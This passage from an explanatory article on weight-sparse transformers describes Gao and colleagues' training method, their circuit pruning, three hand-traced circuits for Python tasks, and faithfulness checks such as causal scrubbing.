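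### Why fewer connections should help

In a dense model with 1,024 channels, each MLP neuron has 1,024 incoming weights, so it can read a concept spread over 200 channels as easily as one that has its own channel. A neuron with ten incoming weights can read at most ten of those 200 channels. If the concept has its own channel, the neuron needs only one weight to read it and can use the other nine for something else.

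Gao and colleagues reason that setting almost every weight to zero discourages a model from distributing a concept over many channels or using more neurons than the concept needs. This constraint only discourages superposition, whereas the separate channels of a Transformer Program rule it out, so experiments are needed to tell whether the trained model avoids superposition.

They also wanted circuits built from the model's own neurons and weights, without the approximations that sparse autoencoders and transcoders introduce.

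### Kinds of sparsity

Machine-learning researchers use the word "sparse" for several different properties:

| Kind | What is sparse | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | Few features are active on a given input | Sparse autoencoders |
| Circuit sparsity | Few pairs of features are connected | Jacobian sparse autoencoders |
| Weight sparsity | Few weights are nonzero, whatever the input | Gao and colleagues' models |
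| Expert sparsity | Each token passes through only a few of the MLPs | Mixture-of-experts models |

Gao's short post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains how the three are related. Sparse activations don't imply sparse connections. If two neighbouring layers each have a dictionary of 10,000 features, with only 50 active at a time, there are still 100 million pairs of features that could affect each other on some input. According to a listener's notes on a talk by Gao, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the connections between transcoder features in successive layers are dense, and this was one motivation for the work.

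Weight sparsity gives circuit sparsity automatically, provided that the neurons and channels serve as the features. With most weights at zero, most pairs of neurons and channels have no direct connection, so the interference weights that Olah and colleagues described cannot build up between them. Other methods can also produce circuit sparsity, such as Jacobian sparse autoencoders, which train the dictionary so that each feature depends on few features in the layer before. Gao prefers weight sparsity because it is a simple way to be certain that the connections are sparse, although training takes a great deal of compute. He considers having to train a new model a drawback, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

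Mixture-of-experts models contain many MLPs, called experts, and a small routing network that sends each token to a few of them. Most of the weights are unused for any one token, but nearly all are nonzero, and a neuron inside an expert can still read the whole residual stream. Gao and colleagues therefore count these models as weight-dense.

### One training step

A training step starts in the ordinary way, with the gradient of the loss on a batch of code. Every weight gets a gradient, including the weights that are currently zero. AdamW, a widely used form of gradient descent, then updates all of them. For each weight it keeps a running average of the gradient, $m$, and one of the squared gradient, $v$:

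$$W' = (1-\eta\lambda)\,W-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and $\lambda=0.1$ shrinks every weight slightly towards zero. (The full method also corrects $m$ and $v$ for their starting values.) The constant $\varepsilon$ usually only prevents division by zero and is typically $10^{-8}$, but Gao and colleagues set it to 0.1. This makes steps smaller for weights with very small gradients, which probably helps keep noise from creating useless connections.

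After the update, nearly every weight is nonzero. The training code then keeps the $k$ entries of each matrix with the largest magnitude and sets all the others to zero. The fraction it keeps is the same for every matrix, and the rule also covers biases and token embeddings. For an imaginary matrix with six entries and $k=3$, a step might look like this:

| Entry | Before | Change | After AdamW | After zeroing |
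|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| B | −0.30 | −0.02 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| C | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.05 | **0** |
| D | 0 | +0.06 | 0.06 | **0.06** |
| E | 0 | +0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| F | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |

Entry D has replaced entry C, so one connection has disappeared and another has formed. Entry E loses its 0.04 and starts again from zero at the next step. A missing connection therefore needs a single update large enough to overtake the smallest surviving weight. However, AdamW's running averages carry over between steps, so a gradient that keeps the same sign can produce a larger update later.

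Training has to find both the pattern of connections and their strengths. Because the gradient is dense, absent connections can replace existing ones, but the zeros save little computation during training. Gao and colleagues believe their method could explore different patterns more efficiently.

Choosing which weights to keep is a discrete decision, like choosing what a gate reads in a Transformer Program. But a weight-sparse model doesn't need to be converted at the end of training. Once the number of nonzero weights reaches its target, the model makes every prediction with its sparse weights, and the rest of training adjusts those weights to work together. The model therefore avoids the loss of accuracy that can occur when a soft model is converted to a hard one.

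### Why not a smooth penalty?

A more conventional approach would add a penalty for nonzero weights to the loss. The difficulty is that L0 is a count. Shrinking a weight from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the count unchanged, so the penalty has no useful gradient. Louizos and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2018. Their method multiplies each weight by a random gate $z_j$ between 0 and 1, drawn from a relative of the Gumbel-Softmax distribution that often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1. Training minimises

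$$\text{loss}+c\sum_j P(z_j\neq 0)$$

The sum is the expected number of nonzero weights. It changes smoothly with the gates' probabilities, and the constant $c$ controls how much influence the sum has.

Gao and colleagues compared this with their top-$k$ rule on a toy language-modelling task. At high values of $c$, the penalised model often switched off all its weights and could no longer learn. They improved the method by starting from an already sparse model and removing the incentive to go below a set number of weights, but the loss was still slightly higher than with the top-$k$ rule at every level of sparsity.

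The comparison covers only a small task and measures loss, not readability. But the top-$k$ rule also has the practical advantage of setting L0 exactly. With a penalty, researchers would have to adjust $c$ until L0 was roughly what they wanted, which would make it much harder to compare models of different widths at the same L0.

### From dense to sparse

The model starts dense. In most runs, the number of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training and then stays at its target. Gao and colleagues got better results for their largest, sparsest models by spreading the decrease over 80% of training.

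A straight line is gentle at first and very abrupt at the end. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small weight-sparse models on simple stories and used an exponential fall instead, which cuts the number by the same factor at every step. For a target of 1 in 1,000, the two schedules would compare as follows:

| Training completed | Nonzero, linear fall | Nonzero, exponential fall | Learning-rate factor, linear fall |
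|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 25% | 50% | 3.2% | 1.4 |
| 45% | 10% | 0.2% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 31.6 |

The linear schedule makes a hundredfold cut in 5% of the training run. Drori found that the exponential schedule gave a slightly lower loss, but only for two-layer models.

Gao and colleagues found that sparser models need higher learning rates, so they multiply the usual learning rate by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$. The last column of the table gives this factor relative to its starting value. The usual rate rises during the first 1% of training and later declines, and multiplying it by the factor produces a curve with a late, sharp peak, which they call a "sharkfin". Without this adjustment, starting dense brought no benefit. Sparser models plausibly need higher rates because a neuron with fewer inputs needs larger weights to produce the same activity, and larger weights need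 larger steps.

High learning rates can make training unstable, so Gao and colleagues scale the gradient down whenever its root-mean-square size exceeds 1. They describe this clipping as essential. The slow start during the first 1% of training was also critical at higher learning rates.

It is less clear how gradual the fall has to be. Gao and colleagues say that a long fall helps substantially, but they also reached a similar final loss with schedules that finished within the first few training steps. Because of a bug, the embeddings and biases went from dense to sparse in a relatively small number of steps midway through training. Fixing the bug seemed to make the models very slightly worse, so the researchers left it in.

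Zeroing weights can also kill neurons. A neuron's outgoing weights get a gradient only if the neuron is active, and its incoming weights get one only if it has nonzero outgoing weights. If all of a neuron's weights and its bias are zeroed, both gradients are zero, so training can't revive it. To make this less likely, the training code avoids zeroing a value if that would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero values.

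Gao and colleagues are not sure they would use this floor again. It raises the loss, and many neurons still die with it in place. Its effect on interpretability is unclear, and it may keep alive useless neurons that make a random sample of the model look less readable.

### Changes to the architecture

The models resemble GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with several changes that make the sparse weights easier to interpret or more useful. Most had eight layers, 2,048 channels and inputs of up to 256 tokens. With the usual four neurons per channel, that comes to about 400 million weights, including zeros. This matches the size listed for one released model in OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

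**Normalisation.** Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average over all channels. A stream of (3, 0, 0, 1) has an average of 1, so it becomes (2, −1, −1, 0). The two empty channels are now nonzero, and the channel that held 1 is now zero. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square, here about 1.58. The result is (1.90, 0, 0, 0.63), so the empty channels stay at zero. RMSNorm also has a learned scale for each channel, which researchers can multiply into the next weight matrix without making any zero weight nonzero.

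**Activations.** At each point where a layer reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back, the model keeps only the quarter of the values with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. With 2,048 channels, it keeps 512. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse. More than a quarter of the stream's values can still be nonzero, because different layers may write to different channels. Drori applied the same 25% limit directly to the stream and got a slightly lower loss. Weight sparsity also seems to encourage sparse activations without a limit. As Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser, the stream's values became more concentrated in a few large ones.

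**Small heads.** Most models use attention heads with only 16 channels each, compared with 64 in GPT-2. A layer with 2,048 attention channels therefore has 128 heads. Gao and colleagues report anecdotally that small heads seemed more likely to have a single purpose each. However, small heads run less efficiently on current hardware.

**Attention sinks.** Because softmax shares add up to one, an ordinary head has to copy something even when no position matches its query. Some of the weight-sparse models therefore give each head a learned sink, an extra score $b$ that takes a share of the attention but has no value to copy:

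$$A_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Suppose $b$ is 3. If three positions all score 0, each gets about 4% of the attention instead of 33%, and the head writes very little. If the scores are 4, 1 and 1, as in the "Paris is in" example, "Paris" still gets 68%. Gao and colleagues found that sinks gave cleaner attention circuits and had little effect on the loss.

Much of next-token prediction depends on which token tends to follow the current one. In Python, a colon often follows `else`. Learning thousands of such pairs would use up many of the model's few connections, so Gao and colleagues added a bigram table, which has one number for every pair of tokens. The model adds the current token's row to its scores for the next token, which lowers the loss.

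This table is a large exception to weight sparsity. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries, all of which can be nonzero. In a model with 400 million weights, of which 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, the table would have about ten times as many entries as there are nonzero weights elsewhere. But each entry shows how much one token raises or lowers the score of another as the next token, so the table is easier to read than the real-valued classifier in a Transformer Program, whose inputs may be arbitrary codes.

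Most of the models' starting vectors contain no position information, and leaving it out had little effect on the loss. A model that attends only backwards can still learn something about position, because later tokens have more tokens before them. In some earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues gave the model separate position channels that layers could read but not change. This made activity inside the attention heads sparser and easier to interpret.

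### Simple Python as training data

The training data is Python code generated by OpenAI's GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. One part has 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code, and the other has 25 billion tokens meant to be closer to Python as a whole. Some of the smaller experiments used only the simple part.

Gao and colleagues took the idea from TinyStories, a 2023 project that trained very small language models on simple stories so that they could produce coherent text. They hoped that simpler code would lead small models to form interesting circuits, but they did not test whether it made a difference, so some of the readability may come from the data. Using only Python also keeps the vocabulary small, which makes the bigram table small enough to be practical. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and a table of all their pairs would need 2.5 billion entries.

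### Making a model wider without adding weights

In a dense model, a wider layer gives every neuron more inputs. If L0 stays fixed, widening has the opposite effect. Take a matrix that connects 1,024 channels to 4,096 neurons, with 1% of its weights nonzero, and double both sides:

| | Original | Twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Channels × neurons | 1,024 × 4,096 | 2,048 × 8,192 |
| Possible connections | 4,194,304 | 16,777,216 |
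| Nonzero weights | 41,943 | 41,943 |
| Share nonzero | 1% | 0.25% |
| Average inputs per neuron | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| Average neurons reading each channel | 41 | 20.5 |

The wider layer can do everything the original could, because the new channels and neurons can be left unused. It can also do more, because each nonzero weight can be in four times as many positions. Specifying each position therefore takes two more bits, so the pattern of connections can hold roughly 84,000 more bits in total. Two concepts that shared a neuron in the original can each have their own, and each neuron has half as many inputs to explain.

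The matrix's fixed number of weights limits this process. Another doubling would leave an average of 2.6 inputs per neuron, too few to give every neuron four.

Drori's two-layer models give a real example, although he did not match their numbers of nonzero weights exactly. The last column follows from the width and the share of nonzero weights:

| Channels | Share nonzero | Nonzero weights | Average inputs per MLP neuron |
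|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 1.4 million | 128 |
| 1,024 | 1/64 | 0.5 million | 16 |
| 3,072 | 1/200 | 1.3 million | 15 |
| 4,096 | 1/500 | 0.9 million | 8 |

The model with 3,072 channels has nearly as many nonzero weights as the dense one. It is 24 times as wide, but a typical neuron in it takes input from about 15 channels, compared with 128 in the dense model.

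## Isolating and reading the circuit for a single task

A neuron with 15 inputs is much easier to study than one with thousands, but a whole weight-sparse model is still too large to read. The models that Gao and colleagues compared had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, so they studied one narrow behaviour at a time. They removed everything the model did not need for it, then tried to work out what the remaining parts do.

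### Twenty choices between two tokens

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks by hand, in each of which the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. One task is to close a string with the matching quotation mark. After `print("hello`, the right token is `")`, and after `print('hello`, it is `')`. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the opening quote, so the model has to use that quote to choose correctly.

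Another task requires the model to track a variable's type. After `current = set()`, a later line that begins with `current` should continue with `.add`, which adds an item to a set. After `current = ""`, the variable is a string, so the line should continue with `+=`. Several lines of unrelated code can separate the assignment from the later line.

Most of the other tasks also test Python syntax. For example, the model has to predict a colon after `while True` but a new line after `return True`. One task depends more on meaning, because the model has to predict from a file's name whether the program will read or write the file.

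These tasks are easy for a programmer and have clear answers, so researchers can measure how well a reduced model still performs. But they cover only a tiny part of what the model learned. A circuit for the quote task explains how the model chooses between two tokens, not how it predicts the words inside the string.

### Learning which nodes to keep

In these circuits, a node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one residual channel at a point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. An edge is one nonzero weight joining two nodes. The smallest MLP circuit, a single neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges. A model with eight layers and 2,048 channels has about 180,000 nodes.

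Pruning gives every node a switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data, which Gao and colleagues call mean ablation. Suppose a channel averages 0.2 but rises to 1.0 at an opening quote. With the switch off, it is 0.2 everywhere, so later layers can't use it to find the quote. They still get the constant 0.2, which they may need to work normally and which they would lose if the channel were set to zero.

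Each switch has the same setting at every token and for every prompt in the task. Gao and colleagues therefore call the resulting circuit global, and the same circuit has to produce both possible answers. Some other methods find a separate circuit for each input.

Gao and colleagues also tried activation patching, which replaces a node's activation with its value on the other prompt in the pair. This made it easier to get good scores, but it missed parts of the computation. In the version of the variable task where names vary, both prompts in a pair still use the same name. A node that copies the name has the same value on both, so patching doesn't change it and the node wrongly appears unnecessary.

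With 180,000 switches, there are far too many combinations to test. Gao and colleagues instead used gradient descent again, this time leaving the model's weights alone and training only the switches. Each node $i$ has a number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, and its switch $m_i$ is on when that number is positive:

$$\tilde x_i=m_i\,x_i+(1-m_i)\,\bar x_i,\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\tau_i>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

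Here $x_i$ is the node's normal activation and $\bar x_i$ is its average. Training minimises the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node that is on:

$$\text{task loss}+c\sum_i m_i$$

The constant $c$ starts at 0.0001. At that value, removing 100 nodes is worthwhile if it raises the task loss by less than 0.01.

The true gradient is zero almost everywhere, as with the gates in a Transformer Program. Unlike those gates, the switches are fully on or off even during training, and only the gradient is approximate. The pruning code calculates the gradient as if each switch were a smooth sigmoid curve instead of a step. With the initial settings, the slope of this curve is 0.25 at $\tau_i=0$ and about 0.20 at either end of the range. Even a node that is off therefore gets a gradient, and training can switch it back on if that would reduce the task loss enough.

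If a node's activation always equals its average, switching the node off changes nothing, so the task gradient on $\tau_i$ is zero. The penalty alone then pushes $\tau_i$ down until the node is off.

At the start, with the initial settings, practically every node is on. Once training ends, two steps remain:

1. The pruning code searches for the number of nodes that gives exactly the target loss, which is 0.15 unless stated otherwise. This number sometimes differs a lot from the number of nodes that training left on.
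2. It then adjusts the model's final scores by multiplying them all by one number and adding another, because pruned models often give the right answer with too much or too little confidence.

A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. Assigning 50% to each of the two answers would give a loss of 0.69.

The adjustment to the final scores can lower the loss considerably. If the right answer's score is 1 higher than the wrong one's, its probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Doubling all the scores raises the probability to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.13, which meets the target without adding any nodes. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

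Pruning also depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate and $c$. An automatic search tries 256 combinations for each model and task, so covering all 20 tasks for one model takes 5,120 pruning runs. The first attempts are usually poor, but results improve dramatically towards the end. The pruning method found much smaller circuits than a simpler one that ranks nodes by how strongly the gradient links them to the task loss, though no one knows whether these are the smallest possible. Gao and colleagues had to remove more unnecessary nodes by hand before they could read the circuits.

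### Circuits one sixteenth the size

To test whether weight sparsity helps, Gao and colleagues pruned a weight-sparse model and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss (the loss on ordinary code). They matched this loss because a less capable model might have smaller circuits simply because it computes less. They pruned both models to a range of target task losses and averaged the number of edges over the tasks. At any given task loss, the weight-sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

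The average circuit sizes are geometric means, which keep one very large circuit from dominating. The geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 edges is 100, while the ordinary average is 505. Even so, the averages for weight-sparse models were typically in the hundreds or thousands of edges. The circuits that Gao and colleagues explain in detail are much smaller.

Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how edges are counted. Pruning removes only nodes, so every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes stays in the circuit. Suppose pruning leaves 20 channels and 30 neurons that read from them. In a dense model, these have 600 edges, including many that may hardly matter. If each neuron in a weight-sparse model reads only two of the 20 channels, the same number of nodes has 60 edges. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be better and might shrink the dense circuits considerably.

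A replication that counted nodes instead suggests that this is not the whole explanation. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori pruned his story models for three tasks:

- **Pronouns:** choose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence.
- **Indirect objects:** choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him".
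- **Questions:** decide whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop.

On the first two tasks, the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from counting edges, though it varies by task.

Circuit size also depends on what happens to the nodes that pruning removes. Drori found that setting them to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than fixing them at their average values. When he used averages, the circuit for choosing the right pronoun needed around 100 nodes, which he considered a lot for such a simple task. Node and edge counts are therefore only clear when reported with the pruning method and target loss used to obtain them.

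Sparse weights don't guarantee smaller circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) studied vision transformers, which classify images, and removed weights after training instead of restricting them throughout training. In one test, removing 70% of the weights increased the share of the model's nodes in its circuits from 19.8% to about 20.9%. Image classification differs in many ways from predicting Python, so this doesn't contradict the 16-fold result, but it suggests that the benefit comes from how the model learns under the restriction and not simply from having fewer weights.

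A small circuit can still be hard to understand if its individual parts are complicated. A node that is either on or off is easier to describe than one whose exact value matters. Gao and colleagues allowed each node in a circuit only two values and measured how much worse the task loss became. The results were noisy, but this simplification generally worked better when the model had more nonzero weights. Those models also had larger circuits, so adding weights made them easier to interpret by one measure and harder by the other.

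For these reasons, Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. To find out whether people could understand the circuits, they studied three by hand. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, so these are favourable examples. Each circuit took a researcher roughly a day, including removing leftover nodes and changing activations to check that each node behaves as described.

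### Closing a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it takes two steps. The first happens at the opening quote. One neuron in the model's first MLP layer detects a double quote, and another detects a single quote. Both write to the same two residual channels, but with different signs:

| Token | Double-quote neuron | Single-quote neuron | Quote detector channel | Quote type channel |
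|---|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | On | Off | Positive | Positive |
| `('` | Off | On | Positive | Negative |

One channel therefore records that there is an opening quote, and the other records which kind it is.

The second step happens much later in the model, in layer 10, at the position where the string should end. An attention head there uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so it attends mostly to the opening quote, wherever that is. For example, if the quote scores 6 and 20 other tokens score 0, the quote gets 95% of the attention. The head copies the quote type to the current position, where a positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

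Six of the nine edges belong to the two neurons, each of which reads one channel and writes to two. The other three belong to the head. Its key and value read one channel each, and it writes its result to one channel. The query doesn't read any channel in this circuit because a constant is enough.

Gao and colleagues tested the constant query on ordinary Python code as well as on the task. Fixing the query at one value raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, about 18% of the 0.000147 increase from setting it to zero. A constant therefore avoids most of the loss increase caused by removing the query, but the remainder suggests that the query varies usefully in some other contexts.

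Gao and colleagues also looked at how the nodes behave across the training data. The channel that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero outside strings. This pattern is much more general than the task requires, but they say they picked this node as an especially clear example and that not all nodes are like it. The nine edges do not obviously explain why the channel returns to zero after a string ends, since the head can still attend to the opening quote. Other parts of the model probably help return it to zero.

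The two neurons, the key and query channel, and the value channel are connected to the rest of the network by 41 edges. Nine of these are in the circuit, and the other 32 presumably matter for other behaviours. Because there are so few edges, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out this circuit by following them, without using the quote task to find it.

### Counting brackets

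In the bracket task, the model has to finish a Python list. A flat list such as `[5, 3, 11` needs one closing bracket, and a nested list such as `[[5, 3, 11` needs two. `]]` is a single token, so the model again chooses between two tokens. Gao and colleagues studied this task in a different model, which has the attention sinks described in the previous section.

The circuit they describe has three steps:

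1. **Detecting:** The token `[` activates three residual channels, and an attention head in layer 2 adds them up in a single value channel. This value is high at every opening bracket.
2. **Averaging:** The head's query is almost zero, so it attends equally to every token so far. It writes the average of the value channel to one residual channel, which Gao and colleagues call the nesting depth.
3. **Applying a threshold:** A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query and has a strong attention sink. When the average is low, nearly all the attention goes to the sink and the head writes almost nothing. When it is high, the head attends to actual tokens and writes a signal that favours `]]`.

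The name "nesting depth" slightly overstates what the circuit measures. The channel seems to hold the share of tokens that are opening brackets, and nothing in the description subtracts one when a row closes. In `[[1, 2], [3, 4`, for example, the depth at the end is two, but there are three opening brackets. The share is still often enough to distinguish nested lists from flat ones.

This suggests how the model could fail. Suppose the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for a flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat.

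An extra opening bracket earlier in the code should cause the opposite mistake. The table shows both cases with made-up numbers, where the layer 4 head's attention score at every token is 60 times the average and the sink's score is 11.

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Attention to actual tokens | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 6% | `]` |
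| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 96% | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1% | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 82% | `]]` (wrong) |

Both predictions were correct. Gao and colleagues put a comment ending in an unmatched bracket, `# Don't get distracted: [`, above a flat list, and the model closed the list with `]]`. They also tested nested lists with up to about 70 elements. As the lists got longer, the nesting-depth channel weakened and the probability of `]]` fell, until the model output `]` instead. This happened in the complete model as well as the pruned circuit.

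These tests are the strongest evidence that the explanation is useful, because it correctly predicted the model's mistakes on inputs outside the task. A description can fit the examples that researchers used to write it and still be wrong about other inputs. In the work on Transformer Programs, researchers instead found the mistakes by testing and then used the code to explain them.

Gao and colleagues report that the long-list failure also occurred in dense models of similar capability. Researchers can therefore use a circuit from a weight-sparse model to find a weakness in a dense one. The dense models may not use the same circuit, though, because any model that detects nesting by averaging over the whole context could have this problem, whichever heads and channels it uses.

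Producing a simple account of this circuit took more manual work than it did for string closing. Gao and colleagues' simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the pruned circuit also contained parts that seemed to repeat or amplify the same signals. Attention layer 3 also wrote to the nesting-depth channel, in a pattern that closely followed layer 2's, and a late MLP layer amplified the signal for `]]`. Gao and colleagues removed these parts and multiplied the signals from the earlier layers to compensate.

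This kind of simplification can hide real complexity, because a part that looks like an amplifier may also do something else. To check, they replaced each part's output with a simple linear function of the earlier signal and measured the effect on ordinary Python code:

| Part | Increase in loss if set to zero | Increase in loss if replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3's contribution to nesting depth | 0.0040 | 0.0007 |
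| Late MLP | 0.00027 | 0.00006 |

In both cases, the replacement avoided about four fifths of the damage. That supports the view that these parts mostly amplify, but it leaves roughly a fifth of their effect unexplained. Gao and colleagues think the redundancy is probably harmless. They call themselves "reasonably confident" in this account, compared with "confident" in their account of string closing.

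The circuit also has many more connections to other parts of the model. The six channels in the simplified account have a total of 283 edges to the rest of the network. The account leaves out another 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which have 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples from the task.

### Tracking a variable's type

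The third circuit is for a simpler version of the variable task, in which the variable is always called `current`. Gao and colleagues believe that the model uses two attention heads, one after the other. Take code that begins with `current = set()` and later reaches another `current`:

1. At the token `set()`, a head in layer 4 attends to recent tokens and copies in the information that the variable's name is `current`. The position now holds both the name and the type.
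2. At the later `current`, a head in layer 6 looks for positions that hold the same name. It finds `set()` and copies the type, which favours `.add`.

If the code begins with `current = ""`, the same steps copy the information that the variable is a string, and the model predicts `+=`.

This is very similar to the induction head in the small Transformer Program that matched letters with numbers. But the weight-sparse model compares names through several channels at once instead of through one named variable, which makes its circuit harder to read.

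The account covers four key and query channels and three value channels, with 100 edges to the rest of the network. It is incomplete because Gao and colleagues could not divide the circuit into a few nodes with one clear meaning each. They found that concepts in the more complex tasks were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models, so weight sparsity evidently reduces superposition without eliminating it.

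It is also unclear how far this explanation extends to other variables. The name never changes in this task, so a model could solve it by looking for `set()` or `""` and ignoring the name, although Gao and colleagues infer from the circuit that this model does use the name. The version with varying names is a better test of general variable tracking, but they did not trace its circuit by hand.

OpenAI says partial explanations like this one can still predict a model's behavior, but the published examples of such predictions are the two failures of the bracket circuit. A similar test for variable tracking might check whether the model confuses two variables of different types when their assignments are close together in the code.

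### Reading weights without a task

All three circuits depended on a researcher thinking of a behaviour first and collecting examples of it. This can't explain a whole model unless someone lists everything the model does. The alternative would be to start with the weights and follow the connections, and the totals above give some idea of how difficult that would be:

| Circuit | Parts included in the count | Edges to the rest of the network |
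|---|---|---|
| String closing | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Bracket counting | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 from omitted parts |
| Variable type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

Gao and colleagues expect only the first to be traceable in this way. A reader who started from one of the bracket channels would have to work out which of its many connections belong together, and most of those connections would be unrelated to brackets.

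Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried an automated version of this approach on single weights from MLP layers. For each weight, their method sets the weight to zero and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short Python function meant to identify those tokens, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word". The function can match at most half of all tokens, so it can't succeed by matching nearly every token.

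To test a function, the method switches the weight on only where the function applies. This should restore at least 75% of what was lost by removing the weight, while switching it on only where the function doesn't apply should restore no more than 25%. The language model writes the function using one sample of text, and the test uses other samples that the model was not given.

In a model from Gao and colleagues, about 15% of the sampled nonzero weights reliably passed. The fairest comparison between sparse and dense weights comes from two of Drori's models, which share an architecture and training data. In the sparse model, 9.6% of nonzero weights passed, and in the dense one, 1.5% did. Weights with a large effect on the loss passed more often than average, at a rate of roughly a quarter in the sparse models.

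Sparse training therefore makes single weights easier to explain, but most still have no short description that passes the test. Some of the failures may be due to the method, since a weight can have a clear role that the language model didn't recognise or that takes more than one short rule to describe. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. For example, a rule that a weight matters just after an opening quote doesn't show whether the weight helps to predict the next word or to close the string.

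## Whether the circuits show what the model really computes

Pruning freezes most of a model, so the circuit it leaves is in effect a new network. Even if that circuit is small and easy to read, it may solve the task in a way that the full model doesn't. Suppose one node in the full model raises the score of some token whenever a man's name appears, and another lowers it by the same amount, so the name has no effect on the score. If pruning keeps the first node and freezes the second, the name will raise the score in the circuit.

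### Keeping the circuit and removing it

Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits are sufficient and whether they are necessary. A circuit is sufficient if it can still do the task when every other node is frozen at its average value. The circuits meet the target loss in this test, but this is weak evidence because pruning searches for nodes that meet that target.

To test whether a circuit is necessary, the researchers froze only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running. Although these nodes are a tiny fraction of the total, the model became much worse at the task, and freezing larger circuits did slightly more damage. This is better evidence, because pruning doesn't train the switches to cause that damage. The result makes it unlikely that the circuits consist of nodes the model ignores. But a model can depend on a node and still use it differently than the circuit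 does.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a stricter test. As Gao and colleagues describe it, it has two conditions:

1. If an explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping them must not affect performance.
2. If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it takes on the training data must not affect performance.

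In the string-closing circuit, for example, a positive value in the quote type channel means a double quote. If the value is 0.5 on one prompt and 2 on another, the swapping condition requires the circuit to work equally well with either. The condition on irrelevant nodes would apply, for instance, to a node outside the circuit that is 1 on a fifth of all tokens and 0 on the rest. Mean ablation holds this node at 0.2, whereas causal scrubbing would sometimes set it to 0 and sometimes to 1, and the circuit would have to work despite the variation.

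Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. In early tests, the condition on irrelevant nodes alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation. They still think mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is reasonable for nodes chosen at random, but pruning searches an enormous number of possible circuits for one that works, so it can find the rare cases in which unnatural activations help.

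### Two values per node

The experiment that allows each node only two values bears on the swapping condition. If a node merely signals whether something is present, its exact strength shouldn't matter. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced each node's activation $x$ with one of two levels:

$$\psi(x)=\begin{cases}\ell & \text{if } x<(\ell+r)/2\\ r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With levels of 0.1 and 0.9, an activation of 0.4 becomes 0.1 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.9. To find starting levels for a node, they tried cutting its observed range a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up. For each cut, they used the average activation below it and the average above it as the two levels. They kept the pair that harmed performance least, then trained the circuit while gradually replacing each node's original activation with the two-level step.

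Many circuits still worked in the two-value test, but not all. One node in the bracket task has three meaningful values: outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. Some attention keys grow steadily through the input, which lets a head favour recent tokens. These nodes are understandable, so an explanation can still be correct if it fails the test, but it has to cover how strongly a node is active as well as when.

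### Drori's replication

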